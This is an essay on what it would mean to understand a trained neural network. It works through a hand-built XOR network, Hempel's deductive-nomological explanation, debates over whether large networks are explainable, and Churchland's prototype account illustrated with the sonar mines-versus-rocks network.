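# What it would mean for people to understand a trained neural network: deduction, recognition of types, and mechanism

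## What is left to understand when every weight is known?

Neural networks are computer programs that turn one list of numbers into another through many small, connected steps of arithmetic. A learning procedure, not a programmer, finds the numbers that govern those steps. Such networks recognise images, forecast the weather and write text. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number in it and repeat every step, but the people who build these networks commonly say they do not understand them. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to supply the missing understanding. What is missing depends partly on facts about networks and partly on what counts as explaining or understanding something, which philosophers of science have disagreed about since the 1940s.

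### Units, weights and training

A neural network is built from units. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the textbook chapter *Neural Networks*, define a unit as a device that multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products to one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. In their example, the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the bias is 0.5, so the total is 0.87. An S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 turns this total into 0.70. The result is the unit's activation, which other units can take as an input. A simpler activation function, max(0, z), where z is the total, is more common in practice. It leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

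A network's units are arranged in layers, with the data at one end, the answer at the other and one or more hidden layers in between. Despite the name, anyone can print out what a hidden unit is doing. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that the layers are called hidden because the training examples specify what the output should be but not what these layers should do.

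Training usually starts from random weights. For each example, the procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights a little. The simplest version is the delta rule, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. It changes each weight by the product of the error, the sending unit's activation and a small constant. If a unit should give 1 but gives 0.4, the sending unit's activation is 1 and the constant is 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.06. Networks with hidden layers need an extension, backpropagation, which works out how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed, and using the network means only running the arithmetic forwards.

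Two units with activations 0.2 and 0.7 correspond to a point on a sheet of graph paper, and a hundred units correspond to a point in a hundred-dimensional space. The closer two points are in this activation space, the more alike the patterns of activity they represent. When Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence, nouns such as "boy" and "cat" produced hidden patterns that lay close together and some way from those of the verbs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks with the same layout but different random starting weights often divide up the space in similar ways, even when their individual weights differ greatly. Comparing two networks weight by weight can therefore fail to show that they do the same job in much the same way.

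Anyone can read the weights of a trained network, but reading them does not seem to help. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) quotes Joel Dudley, who worked on Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from hospital records, as saying "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Dudley knew how the training went and could have looked up any weight, and more facts of that kind would not have changed his mind. Quantity is surely part of the trouble. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that a network that recognises objects takes under 100 lines of code to define but has millions of weights after training. But quantity cannot be the whole answer until someone says what a person would gain from reading the weights if there were only a few. Definitions from within the field are little use here.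 *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) describes interpretability as, very roughly, the degree to which people understand machine learning algorithms, which leaves "understand" unexplained.

### A network with nine numbers

It helps to have a network in which quantity is no obstacle. The one below comes from *Deep Feedforward Networks*. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either off (0) or on (1), two hidden units and one output:

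h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Nine numbers fix it completely. The four weights into the hidden units are all 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the weights into the output are 1 and −2, and the output's own bias is 0. Four combinations of inputs are possible:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
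| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The table covers every on/off case, so it proves that the network computes this function, which logicians call exclusive or.

A single unit could not do this. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved it in 1969 for units that output 1 when their total exceeds 0 and output 0 otherwise. Suppose the unit has weights w1 and w2 and bias b. With both inputs off, the total is b, which must not exceed 0. With one input on, the total is w1 + b or w2 + b. Both must exceed 0, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, must too. Since b is zero or negative, subtracting one b leaves w1 + w2 + b, which still exceeds 0. But that is the total with both inputs on, when the unit should output 0. The hidden layer solves this by mapping both cases with one input on to the same point in activation space, (1, 0), while both inputs off maps to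 (0, 0) and both on maps to (2, 1). A straight line can then separate the cases that need a 1 from those that need a 0.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville picked the nine numbers by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. It could arrive at these numbers, since they give no error, but according to the chapter it would usually stop at less tidy values in practice. A real trained network would therefore be harder to understand than this example.

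Someone might want an explanation of a single output (why the network gave 0 when both inputs were on), of a general ability (how it manages to give 1 in just the right cases), or of its origin (why training ended with this network when others have the same table). Doubling both weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it, for example, gives a different network with the same outputs. The nine numbers explain the single output, because a few sums reproduce it. They don't explain the origin, which requires knowing the starting weights, the examples and the training rule. The general ability is a less clear case. The table shows that the network has it, and the numbers are in some sense enough to show how, but a person can study both and still not see how the network does it.

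People who argue about explaining networks often have different items on this list in mind. Jessica Thompson, writing about networks as models of the brain, thinks the pressing philosophical questions are which phenomena need explaining and what would count as a valid explanation of them. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that the divide-and-conquer strategy of much current work fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. Their objection concerns the general ability, and explanations of single outputs, however many, would not answer it.

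### Having an explanation and understanding it

One person can give another an explanation, but the recipient may not understand it. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart (2025) treats an explanation as an argument that leads to a statement of what needs explaining and that meets some extra condition, such as containing a law or describing a mechanism. According to Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, virtually all philosophers accept that someone can possess an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by learning it by rote, as a student could do with the three formulas above.

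Explanatory understanding, the kind at issue here, is understanding why or how something happens, not just knowing that it happens. Philosophers distinguish it from objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, as when someone understands Roman history. These connections may be explanatory, but they may also be correlations or logical links.

Understanding is also different from the feeling of understanding. People tend to accept an explanation because it gives them the pleasant feeling that something has clicked. J. D. Trout warned in 2002 that people have felt the same satisfaction with explanations that explain very little by present standards, and psychologists have since measured how far the feeling can mislead. Beisbart leaves the feeling out of his account altogether. If the feeling is no guide, we need an outward test of understanding instead.

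The usual candidate is the ability to answer what-if questions by saying how the outcome would differ if an input or a part were different. Khalifa and colleagues call this the most prominent kind of reasoning in the literature on understanding and cite a dozen works that discuss it. Alison Hills includes it in her definition. On her view, a person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation and restate it, infer the outcome from the facts that explain it and those facts from the outcome, and make both inferences again for slightly different cases. Similarly, Henk de Regt holds that a scientific theory is intelligible to people who can see its consequences without exact calculation.

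The small network gives two examples of what the test detects. If the weight of −2 were −1, the output with both inputs on would be 2 − 1 = 1, the other rows would not change, and the network would compute "at least one input is on". If both inputs were half on, at 0.5 each, h1 would be 1, h2 would be 0 and the output would be 1, although neither input would be fully on. Someone who has only memorised the table cannot predict either result, and the label "exactly one input is on" doesn't help with the half-on case.

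Anyone with a copy of a network, however, can answer any what-if question about it by changing the number and running the program. Beisbart considers this move for scientists who use networks to study something else, and thinks that at best the scientist and the computer together have understanding, whereas the question was about the human being. So the test has to require that the person answer without running the network. Even then it can be too easy to pass, because a scientist might develop a knack for guessing what a network will do after thousands of runs. Beisbart accepts that this is some objectual understanding, but denies that it is explanatory, because the guesses aren't based on an explanation. What-if questions are therefore better for showing that someone lacks understanding than for showing that they have it.

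### Understanding the world with a network nobody understands

Scientists more often want to understand diseases or storms than the networks they use to study them. Sullivan argues that for this purpose they don't need to understand the networks any better than they already do.

Sullivan starts with a much simpler model. Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. People can learn from this that mild individual preferences could produce segregation, even if they don't know which coin moved when or which programming language a later version of the model uses. Finding out whether such preferences *did* produce segregation in actual cities requires evidence about why people move house. Sullivan calls a shortage of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon "link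 uncertainty".

She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer. Deep Patient falls in between, since it seems to rely partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order a test. The third guesses people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Much of what it tracks is grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, though its makers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Since all three are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty explains why the cancer network helps people understand something about its subject and the face network does not.

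The comparison shows that link uncertainty matters, but not that opacity is harmless. To test that, one would want cases with equally good links and different degrees of opacity. Räz and Beisbart made this point, among others, in a reply to Sullivan. Sullivan had compared a network's inner workings to the way a climate program computes factorials, where the details are irrelevant as long as the answer is right. But a factorial has a well-known definition, and nobody has a comparable description of the function that sorts pictures of handwritten digits. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10^236 possible inputs, and the examples with known answers cover only a minute fraction of them.

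Sullivan also relies on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. Räz and Beisbart object that such a map holds only near the input it describes. In the small network, for example, a small increase in either input lowers the output when both inputs are on, but raises it when both are at 0.2. A saliency map for either case would be correct but would not show what the network computes.

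Their main objection to Sullivan concerns the meaning of "understanding". An opaque network can suggest hypotheses and show that records contain enough information to predict a disease. If that counts as understanding, Sullivan is right, but her claim is fairly weak. If understanding requires something close to the actual explanation, it matters why the network succeeds, because a network can predict well from accidental correlations.

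Beisbart takes a more conciliatory view in a 2025 paper. He imagines a scientist who trains a network on weather data, gets a forecast of a thunderstorm and wants to know why the storm will happen. The scientist can always write the network's work as an argument in which the first premise is the measurements, the second is that the atmosphere behaves as the network's function describes, and the conclusion is that there will be a storm. But the second premise is not a known law, and it names neither a cause nor a mechanism. It might break down into premises that do, but the scientist cannot tell without learning more about the network. An ordinary weather simulation is different, because its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it.

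In an apparent counterexample from 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart points out that they had built Newton's second and third laws into the design, and he calls the case "explanation in, explanation out". He grants, however, that scientists can find out which factors matter by running a network many times with altered inputs, often without looking inside it. This is one way an opaque network contributes to understanding, and it accounts for much of the optimism in Sullivan's camp. But the method yields only parts of an explanation, and only if the scientists already know enough to rule out rival causes.

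That seems a fair settlement, but it doesn't resolve the puzzle about the network itself. Sullivan never denied that opacity can keep people from understanding how a model works. Philosophers offer at least three accounts of what it would take to gain that understanding. Carl Hempel held that people explain an event by deriving a statement of it from at least one law and a description of the conditions. Paul Churchland held that people understand why something happens when their brains activate a suitable prototype, the characteristic pattern of activity for typical members of a class. The mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, hold that people explain what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and their organisation.

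## Does deriving a network's output from its weights explain it?

Hempel's account of explanation looks the most favourable to someone who has only a network's weights, because anyone can derive the network's output from them. Hempel set it out with Paul Oppenheim in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which starts with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises, because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room inside the tube, and the mercury expands only when the heat reaches it. This explanation contains conditions (the tube is glass, it contains mercury, the water is hot) and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

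Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements. The statement of what happened must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws, and the derivation must fail without them. The premises must have empirical content, so that an observation or experiment could in principle test them. Finally, they must be true. Strong evidence is not enough, since people would then have to say that an explanation was correct until contrary evidence turned up and stopped being correct afterwards. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a deductive-nomological explanation, from the Greek word for law. It has this form:

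C1, C2, …, Ck (conditions)

L1, L2, …, Lr (laws)

Therefore E (the event)

Hempel and Oppenheim think an explanation is fully adequate only if the same argument could have predicted the event beforehand. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" falls short, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel defined an explanation in 1965 as an argument that the event "was to be expected" given the explanatory facts. Hempel and Oppenheim also reject the logician W. S. Jevons's view that people can sometimes explain a thing just by pointing out what it resembles or is identical with. Jevons's example was that shooting stars are pieces of comet. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that this explains nothing unless one also assumes the laws by which friction produces heat and light.

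### The small network's output as an argument

The network with nine numbers gives 0 when both inputs are on. As a deductive-nomological argument, the explanation runs:

- Condition: the weights into both hidden units are 1, the hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0.
- Condition: both inputs are 1.
- Law: every unit adds its bias to its weighted inputs, and a hidden unit replaces a negative total with 0.
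- Therefore: h1 = max(0, 1 + 1) = 2, h2 = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and y = 2 − 2·1 = 0.

The argument is valid and its premises are true, but it is harder to say whether it contains a law. For Hempel and Oppenheim, a fundamental law is universal, has no built-in limit to its scope and mentions no particular object. "Every apple in basket b at time t is red" may be true, but nobody would use it to explain why one of the apples is red. They do count general statements about particular objects as derivative laws if these follow from fundamental ones, and give the example of a statement about free fall on the moon.

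"This network gives 0 whenever both inputs are on" looks more like the statement about the apples. The update rule is a better candidate for a law, since it covers every unit of this kind in every network. But it is true by definition, because a device that did something else with its inputs would not be such a unit. Hempel and Oppenheim count truths of this sort as laws, even "A rose is a rose", but they insist that when an explanation is of an empirical fact, its laws cannot all be of this kind.

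So it matters what E is. If E is the statement that a certain function has the value 0 at (1, 1), then E is arithmetic and the argument is a proof with no empirical content. If E is the statement that a computer displayed a 0 at four o'clock, the argument also needs a law that any circuit with a certain construction carries out these additions and multiplications. Physics supports that law, and with it the argument meets all four requirements. The weights then belong among the conditions, because they describe how someone has set up this particular machine. Much of the recent dispute about explaining networks depends on whether the weights are classified this way.

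### Valid derivations that explain nothing

From the late 1950s philosophers collected arguments that meet Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements but do not seem to explain anything. Wesley Salmon reviews the best known in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. In one, the premises are that John Jones regularly took his wife's birth control pills during the past year and that no man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. The conclusion is that Jones did not become pregnant during that year. This follows from the premises, and the general statement is needed to derive it, but the pills had nothing to do with his not becoming pregnant.

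We can build a network version of this example by adding a third hidden unit, h3 = max(0, x1 + x2 + 5), with an output weight of 0. With both inputs on, h3 is 7. Every network with hidden units at 2, 1 and 7, output weights of 1, −2 and 0, and an output bias of 0 outputs 0. This network meets those conditions, so it outputs 0. But the 7 is as irrelevant to the result as Jones's pills, because it is multiplied by 0.

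Salmon notes that technical devices can block such cases when the argument is deductive. For instance, a rule that allows only the premises needed to derive the conclusion would exclude the third unit. But training rarely leaves a weight at exactly 0. If the third unit's output weight were 0.001, the output would be 0.007, and deriving that exact figure would require mentioning the unit. The unit would still not help explain why the network did not output 1. Real networks contain many influences this small, and a full derivation lists them alongside the few that matter.

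Other cases concern direction. People can infer from a sharp fall in a barometer's reading that a storm is coming, and if the connection had no exceptions, the inference would meet the requirements. Yet the reading does not explain the storm, because the state of the atmosphere causes both. Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example is closer to what happens with networks. The height of the pole and the position of the sun explain the length of the shadow, but people can derive the height from the shadow just as well.

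Suppose someone knows eight of the small network's nine numbers and sees it output 0 when both inputs are on. Writing v for the missing output weight, they can reason that 2 + v·1 = 0, so v = −2. This derivation uses the same update rule as before and is just as valid, but it doesn't explain why the weight is −2. The weight is −2 because Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose that number. If gradient descent had found it instead, the explanation would lie in the training. The target answer of 0 for (1, 1) in the training data would have shaped the weight, together with the errors the network made during training. The finished network's output of 0 could not have shaped the weight, because it comes after it.

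Salmon also mentions sailors who, long before Newton, predicted the tides from the position and phase of the moon but could not explain them. Similarly, the four-row table of the small network's outputs can be used to predict those outputs but does not explain them.

The obvious fix is to require that the premises cite causes. Hempel could not easily accept this requirement, because his tradition distrusted talk of causes beyond lawful regularities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that relevance and direction are pragmatic matters, and that an explanation can be useless to everyone and still be an explanation. Few philosophers have found this reply adequate, and Churchland was among those who later offered their own accounts of the same cases.

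Salmon came to argue that a being could predict everything and still lack scientific understanding. Such a being, like the one Laplace described, would have complete knowledge of the laws and the initial state of the universe. It would lack understanding because it would have no concept of causal relevance or of the direction of causation. It could not distinguish a real causal process from the sweep of a searchlight across the sky, in which no position of the beam causes the next.

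For a network, such a predictor can be real, since anyone with the weights and a computer is one. This would not have troubled Hempel, who regarded understanding as a psychological state and his account of explanation as a matter of logic. His position is consistent, but it implies that his account was never intended to describe the understanding that builders of networks say they lack.

### Are large networks explainable already?

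Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that even the largest networks can be explained, and that people who complain otherwise lack understanding rather than an explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network, trained on 41,479 mammograms, that rates the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. It agreed with radiologists on a four-level scale 77 per cent of the time in tests and 90 per cent in clinical use. To explain why it put an image in a certain class, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight and connection and the numbers that make up the image, add the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, and derive the classification from these.

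They claim that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. If an event follows from a law, it also follows from a longer list of laws that together entail that law. One can explain why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet by saying that magnets attract iron and its alloys, or by adding friction, distance and the detailed laws of magnetism. The longer argument is harder to follow, but it is still deductive. They make the same case for three other accounts of explanation: Hempel's extension of his account to statistical laws, Salmon's later theory that people explain events by tracing causal processes and their interactions, and the mechanists' view. They conclude that a network's accuracy trades off against how well people can understand it, not against whether it can be explained. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people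 can understand better.

The central point is sound as far as it goes, since a proof with a million lines is still a proof, but the details are weaker. Their list of premises for the mammogram network includes the output value, which seems to be a slip and can be deleted without harming the argument. If the conclusion is already among the premises, the laws aren't needed to derive it, and Hempel and Oppenheim require that they be needed. Their treatment of irrelevance is a more serious problem. They accept that if salt dissolves in water after someone has cast a spell on it, mentioning the spell makes the explanation worse without destroying it. They add that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. The idle third unit shows that some of it could be, and a person with only the derivation of one output would have trouble telling which parts.

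Yunus Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts what they say about the four accounts but adds another, on which complexity does matter. Michael Friedman in 1974 and Philip Kitcher in the 1980s proposed that scientists explain things by unifying them, that is, by deriving many different facts from few assumptions. Kitcher developed this idea using argument patterns, which consist of sentences with blanks and instructions for filling the blanks. In the sentence "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", for example, A must be the name of an allele, a variant of a gene. A set of patterns unifies better if it yields more kinds of conclusion, contains fewer kinds of premise and has stricter filling instructions. Newton's laws do well on all three criteria. With masses, positions and velocities in the blanks, they yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides. The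 strictness criterion is needed because a pattern such as "All A are B, this is an A, so this is a B" would otherwise unify almost everything.

Prasetya finds that the mammogram network's pattern has strict filling instructions, since only pixel values may go into the blanks. But the pattern applies only to breast images and needs a separate premise for every weight. It therefore unifies very little, so the network is not explainable on Kitcher's account.

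That verdict depends on treating the weights as part of the pattern. Newton's pattern needs a mass, a position and a velocity for every body, but nobody counts these numbers as part of the pattern, because they fill its blanks. If the weights fill blanks too, the pattern is little more than the update rule, and it covers every network of the kind. But then it unifies too easily, because it yields the outputs of the mammogram network in exactly the same way as those of a network with random weights that has learned nothing. It therefore cannot help anyone see what enables the mammogram network to recognise dense tissue. Prasetya is right that something is missing, even if the number of weights is the wrong measure of it. He allows that the verdict could change if people found a smaller set of principles from which the weights followed.

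In *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) respond that unification is a standard for theories as a whole, and that a derivation from a less unified set of patterns still explains, though it may add less to understanding. They also point out that research on networks is quite unified, since people use gradient descent to train many different systems and use the mammogram network's design to sort photographs into over a thousand categories as well. But Kitcher wanted unification to exclude derivations like the one about Jones's pills because they have no place in the most unified set. If derivations from less unified sets also explain, he cannot exclude the one about the pills for that reason. Erasmus and Brunet also quote a passage in which Kitcher concedes that logical derivation may be a "ham-fisted" way to develop his idea, and mentions that Paul Churchland had urged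 him to consider neural networks instead.

In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Andrés Páez argues that none of the four accounts applies to large networks. He objects that a list of weights is a long conjunction of particular facts, which Hempel explicitly said is not a law. This is a fair criticism of Erasmus and colleagues, who put the weights among the law-like premises. But the problem can be fixed as it was for the small network, by putting the weights among the conditions and using a law about what circuits of a certain construction do.

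Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings give equally good predictions. This seems to merge two problems. Training data may indeed fail to determine which of several equivalent networks will result, but anyone who has the finished file can read the weights in it. Only people denied the file by a company are in the position Páez describes. He is right that the effect of each input depends on all the others, but Erasmus and colleagues would agree and call this an obstacle to understanding. He also regards talk of causes inside a network as mere analogy, since the process is mathematical. This objection applies mainly to the causal and mechanistic accounts, and it looks weaker against a network that is running on a machine.

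His best point is that all four accounts deal with single events, such as one classification of one image, while people often want an explanation of a network's general ability. A whole network is more like a law than an event. Hempel and Oppenheim held that scientists explain a law by deriving it from a more comprehensive one, but they admitted in a footnote that they could not say precisely what makes one law more comprehensive than another. Deriving Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's laws explains them, but deriving them from the conjunction of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law about gases does not. Anyone can derive the four rows of the small network's table separately and join them into the whole table, but Hempel and Oppenheim offer no test of whether this explains the network's ability or only spells it out case by case.

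Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" and aim for understanding, which he takes to be success in using a system, such as answering what-if questions about it, repairing it, improving it, or even gaming it. He does not require a model to be strictly true, so a simplified model of a network can provide understanding if it is true enough for the purpose. For example, the rule "the output is 1 when exactly one input is on" would qualify for someone who only uses on/off inputs, though it gives the wrong answer when both inputs are half on.

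### Laws about networks in general

Prasetya's smaller set of principles would most likely come from a theory of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging for deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. They call it learning mechanics and want it to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute.

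Some of its laws concern quantities that training leaves unchanged. Suppose that training moves the weights down the slope of the error in infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as gradient flow. Take a hidden unit of the max(0, z) kind with incoming weights w1 and w2, bias b and outgoing weight v. The quantity

Q = w1² + w2² + b² − v²

then keeps whatever value it had at the start. The reason is a symmetry: multiplying w1, w2 and b by a positive number and dividing v by the same number changes none of the outputs. Physicists derive the conservation of energy and momentum from symmetries in a similar way. Ordinary training takes larger steps and usually estimates the slope from small batches of examples, so it breaks the law slightly, but Simon and colleagues report that it does so in predictable ways.

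In the small network, Q is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 1 for h1 and 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1 for h2. In the equivalent network with both weights into h1 doubled and the weight out of it halved, Q for h1 is 4 + 4 + 0 − 0.25 = 7.75. Gradient flow that starts with Q = 1 for that unit can never reach that network. Hempel and Oppenheim's account works well here, because the argument uses a general law and the starting weights to derive a fact about the later network. The argument explains part of the network's origin, namely why training did not end at one particular alternative with the same table.

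The law does not explain the output at (1, 1). If the weight of −2 were +2, Q for h2 would still be −1, because the formula contains only the square of the weight. But the output at (1, 1) would be 2 + 2·1 = 4.

Other laws describe a whole network by a single number. A network's sharpness measures how strongly the error curves, as the weights change, in the direction where it curves most. When researchers train a typical network by gradient descent on all the examples at once, its sharpness rises and then stays close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A simple case shows where the 2 comes from. If the error is ½λw² for a single weight w, then λ is the sharpness, and each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If η = 0.1, the multiplier is −0.5 when λ = 15, so w swings from side to side and settles down, but it is −1.5 when λ = 25, so the swings grow. The boundary is at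 λ = 20, which is 2/η. In real networks, growing swings carry the weights towards regions where the error curves less, so the sharpness falls again. Nobody yet has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

The best-known regularities are the scaling laws. Within a family of similar designs, the average error on new examples falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation, so researchers can forecast a large network's average error before they train it. They cannot yet reliably derive the exponents from facts about the data and the design, which puts the scaling laws roughly where Kepler's laws were before Newton explained them. A forecast of average error also doesn't identify which images a network will fail on, since two networks with the same average error can fail on different ones.

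Simon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that the most lawful quantities are usually aggregates over many weights and examples, and that a theory that followed individual weights in a practical system "seems all but hopeless". They compare their method to deriving the gas law, PV = nRT, from the limit of infinitely many particles. The gas law explains the pressure in a tyre without locating a single molecule. A radiologist who asks why the network called one mammogram dense needs a more detailed explanation, comparable to one that tracks individual molecules. People can also prove things about an individual trained network, but such proofs start from its weights.

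To explain what a particular network has learned, Simon and colleagues look to mechanistic interpretability, the search for meaningful parts inside trained networks. They compare it to biology and their own project to physics. They doubt that mathematics alone could explain what a network has learned, because functions that mean something to people are so hard to write down. No one can state a formula that tells pictures of dogs from pictures of cats by their pixels, and they say this is why people invented deep learning.

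## What does Churchland say understanding is?

The philosopher Paul Churchland thought that understanding why something happens is much like telling dogs from cats, which people do at a glance and without a formula. Churchland (1989) set out this view in the chapter *On the Nature of Explanation: A PDP Approach*. PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, a 1980s term for computing with neural networks. Hempel had asked how sentences must be related for some of them to explain another. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, a review of the book that contains the chapter, notes that Churchland asked instead what goes on in someone who has understood.

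Churchland says explanatory understanding is the activation of a particular prototype in a well-trained network, by which he means the person's own brain. Fujiwara (藤原, 2022), in *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観* ("Churchland's neurocomputational view of theories"), cites a fuller version, in which the person takes the puzzling case as an instance of a general type for which they already have a detailed, well-informed representation. Churchland got his idea of how a brain could acquire prototypes from artificial networks, especially one that sorted sonar echoes.

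### A network that tells mines from rocks

Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski published their work on the sonar network in 1988. They wanted it to tell the echo of a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from the echo of a rock of roughly the same shape. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description that comes with their data, lists 111 echoes from the cylinder and 97 from rocks, taken at many different angles. Each echo was a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band.

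The network had 60 inputs, one for each number, and two outputs, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock". Gorman and Sejnowski tried it with no hidden units and with a single hidden layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 units. The version with 12 hidden units had 60 × 12 + 12 × 2 = 744 weights, not counting biases. They trained the network by backpropagation, starting from small random weights and going through the examples 300 times.

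Gorman and Sejnowski first divided the 208 echoes at random into 13 groups of 16. They trained the network on 12 groups and tested it on the other, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. With 12 hidden units, the network got 84.7 per cent of the unseen echoes right. Some divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test group contained echoes from angles that were rare in the training groups. They therefore sorted the echoes into clusters of similar echoes and split each cluster between a training set and a test set of 104 echoes each. The network with 12 hidden units then got 90.4 per cent of the test set right, and the version with no hidden units got 73.1 per cent. Three trained people, who judged 100 echoes each, scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have used information in the raw signal that is missing from the 60 numbers.

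Churchland was interested in what training does to the hidden layer. With 12 hidden units, every echo produces a point in a twelve-dimensional activation space. While the weights are random, the points for cylinders are not systematically separated from the points for rocks. Training changes the weights until the two output units respond differently to cylinder and rock echoes, and by then the space has a cylinder region and a rock region. Typical cylinder echoes produce points near the middle of the cylinder region, and odd or noisy ones produce points towards its edge. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, describe a prototype as the centre point of such a region, or a small volume within it.

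In an invented example with three hidden units, a typical cylinder produces the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and a typical rock produces (0.2, 0.9, 0.3). A new echo produces (0.8, 0.2, 0.6). Its distance from the cylinder prototype is the square root of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04, or about 0.24, and its distance from the rock prototype is about 0.97, so it counts as the echo of a slightly unusual cylinder. It doesn't have to match the prototype exactly, and Fujiwara points out that a creature can have a prototype without ever having met a perfectly typical case.

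Churchland also used the example of NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce English text. Its task was only to produce the right sound for each letter, but its hidden units' activation patterns for vowels ended up in one part of the activation space and those for consonants in another. Churchland took this to suggest that a network can arrive at something like our ordinary concepts without storing definitions of them.

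### From recognising to understanding

Someone sees what looks like a piece of string sticking out of a bush, then realises it is a mouse's tail. In Churchland's account, the sight of the tail has activated the person's mouse prototype, which contains far more than the person saw: whiskers, a pointed nose, a tendency to bolt. The additional information comes from the weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons, which earlier encounters with mice have shaped. Churchland calls this filling-in vector completion, where a vector is the list of activations across a group of neurons. A prototype in the sonar network has 12 elements, while Churchland estimated, according to McCauley, that a typical one in the brain has at least a hundred million.

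Churchland held that spotting a mouse and explaining something are "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". One of his examples, as Fujiwara reports it, is the bands on the surface of Jupiter. People who see the planet as a rotating plastic body (here, one that can change shape) understand why it has bands, because they already know a good deal about how such bodies behave. They can also anticipate things they haven't yet observed, which someone who merely has a name for the case can't do.

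One of Churchland's reasons for preferring this picture to deduction was that understanding often comes all at once, even in complicated scientific cases. If understanding meant deducing something from laws, a person would first have to search an enormous stock of beliefs for the right laws and conditions, then put the argument together. A network does no such search, because its weights turn the input directly into an activation pattern.

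Animals and infants have some understanding too. A cat that sees a mouse run behind a sofa may go and wait at the other end, though it has no sentences from which to deduce anything. Adults have sentences but often can't produce the ones that deduction needs. Most people understand why tea spills from a tilted cup, but very few could state a law about it that has no exceptions.

Hempel meant his account as logic, not psychology, so none of this refutes it. It does count against anyone who offers deduction as a description of what understanding is like. Churchland's side had little patience with this distinction between logic and psychology. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Patricia Churchland (Paul's wife and frequent collaborator) and Sejnowski (1990) complain that the dominant tradition in philosophy tackled questions about knowledge with intuition and logic and treated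 the observations of psychologists and neurobiologists as irrelevant. The prototype account still leaves room for deduction, because a person can arrive at the right prototype by working through an argument as well as by looking.

Hempel and Oppenheim would probably have found this account too close to Jevons's remark about shooting stars and comets, which they rejected because it left out the laws of friction and heat. Churchland could reply that if someone's prototype of a solid object rushing through air already includes getting hot and glowing, then activating it supplies what the laws would have supplied, even if the person can't state them. But this depends on what the prototype contains, and for someone who knows "comet" only as a word, Jevons's remark is still as empty as Hempel and Oppenheim said it was.

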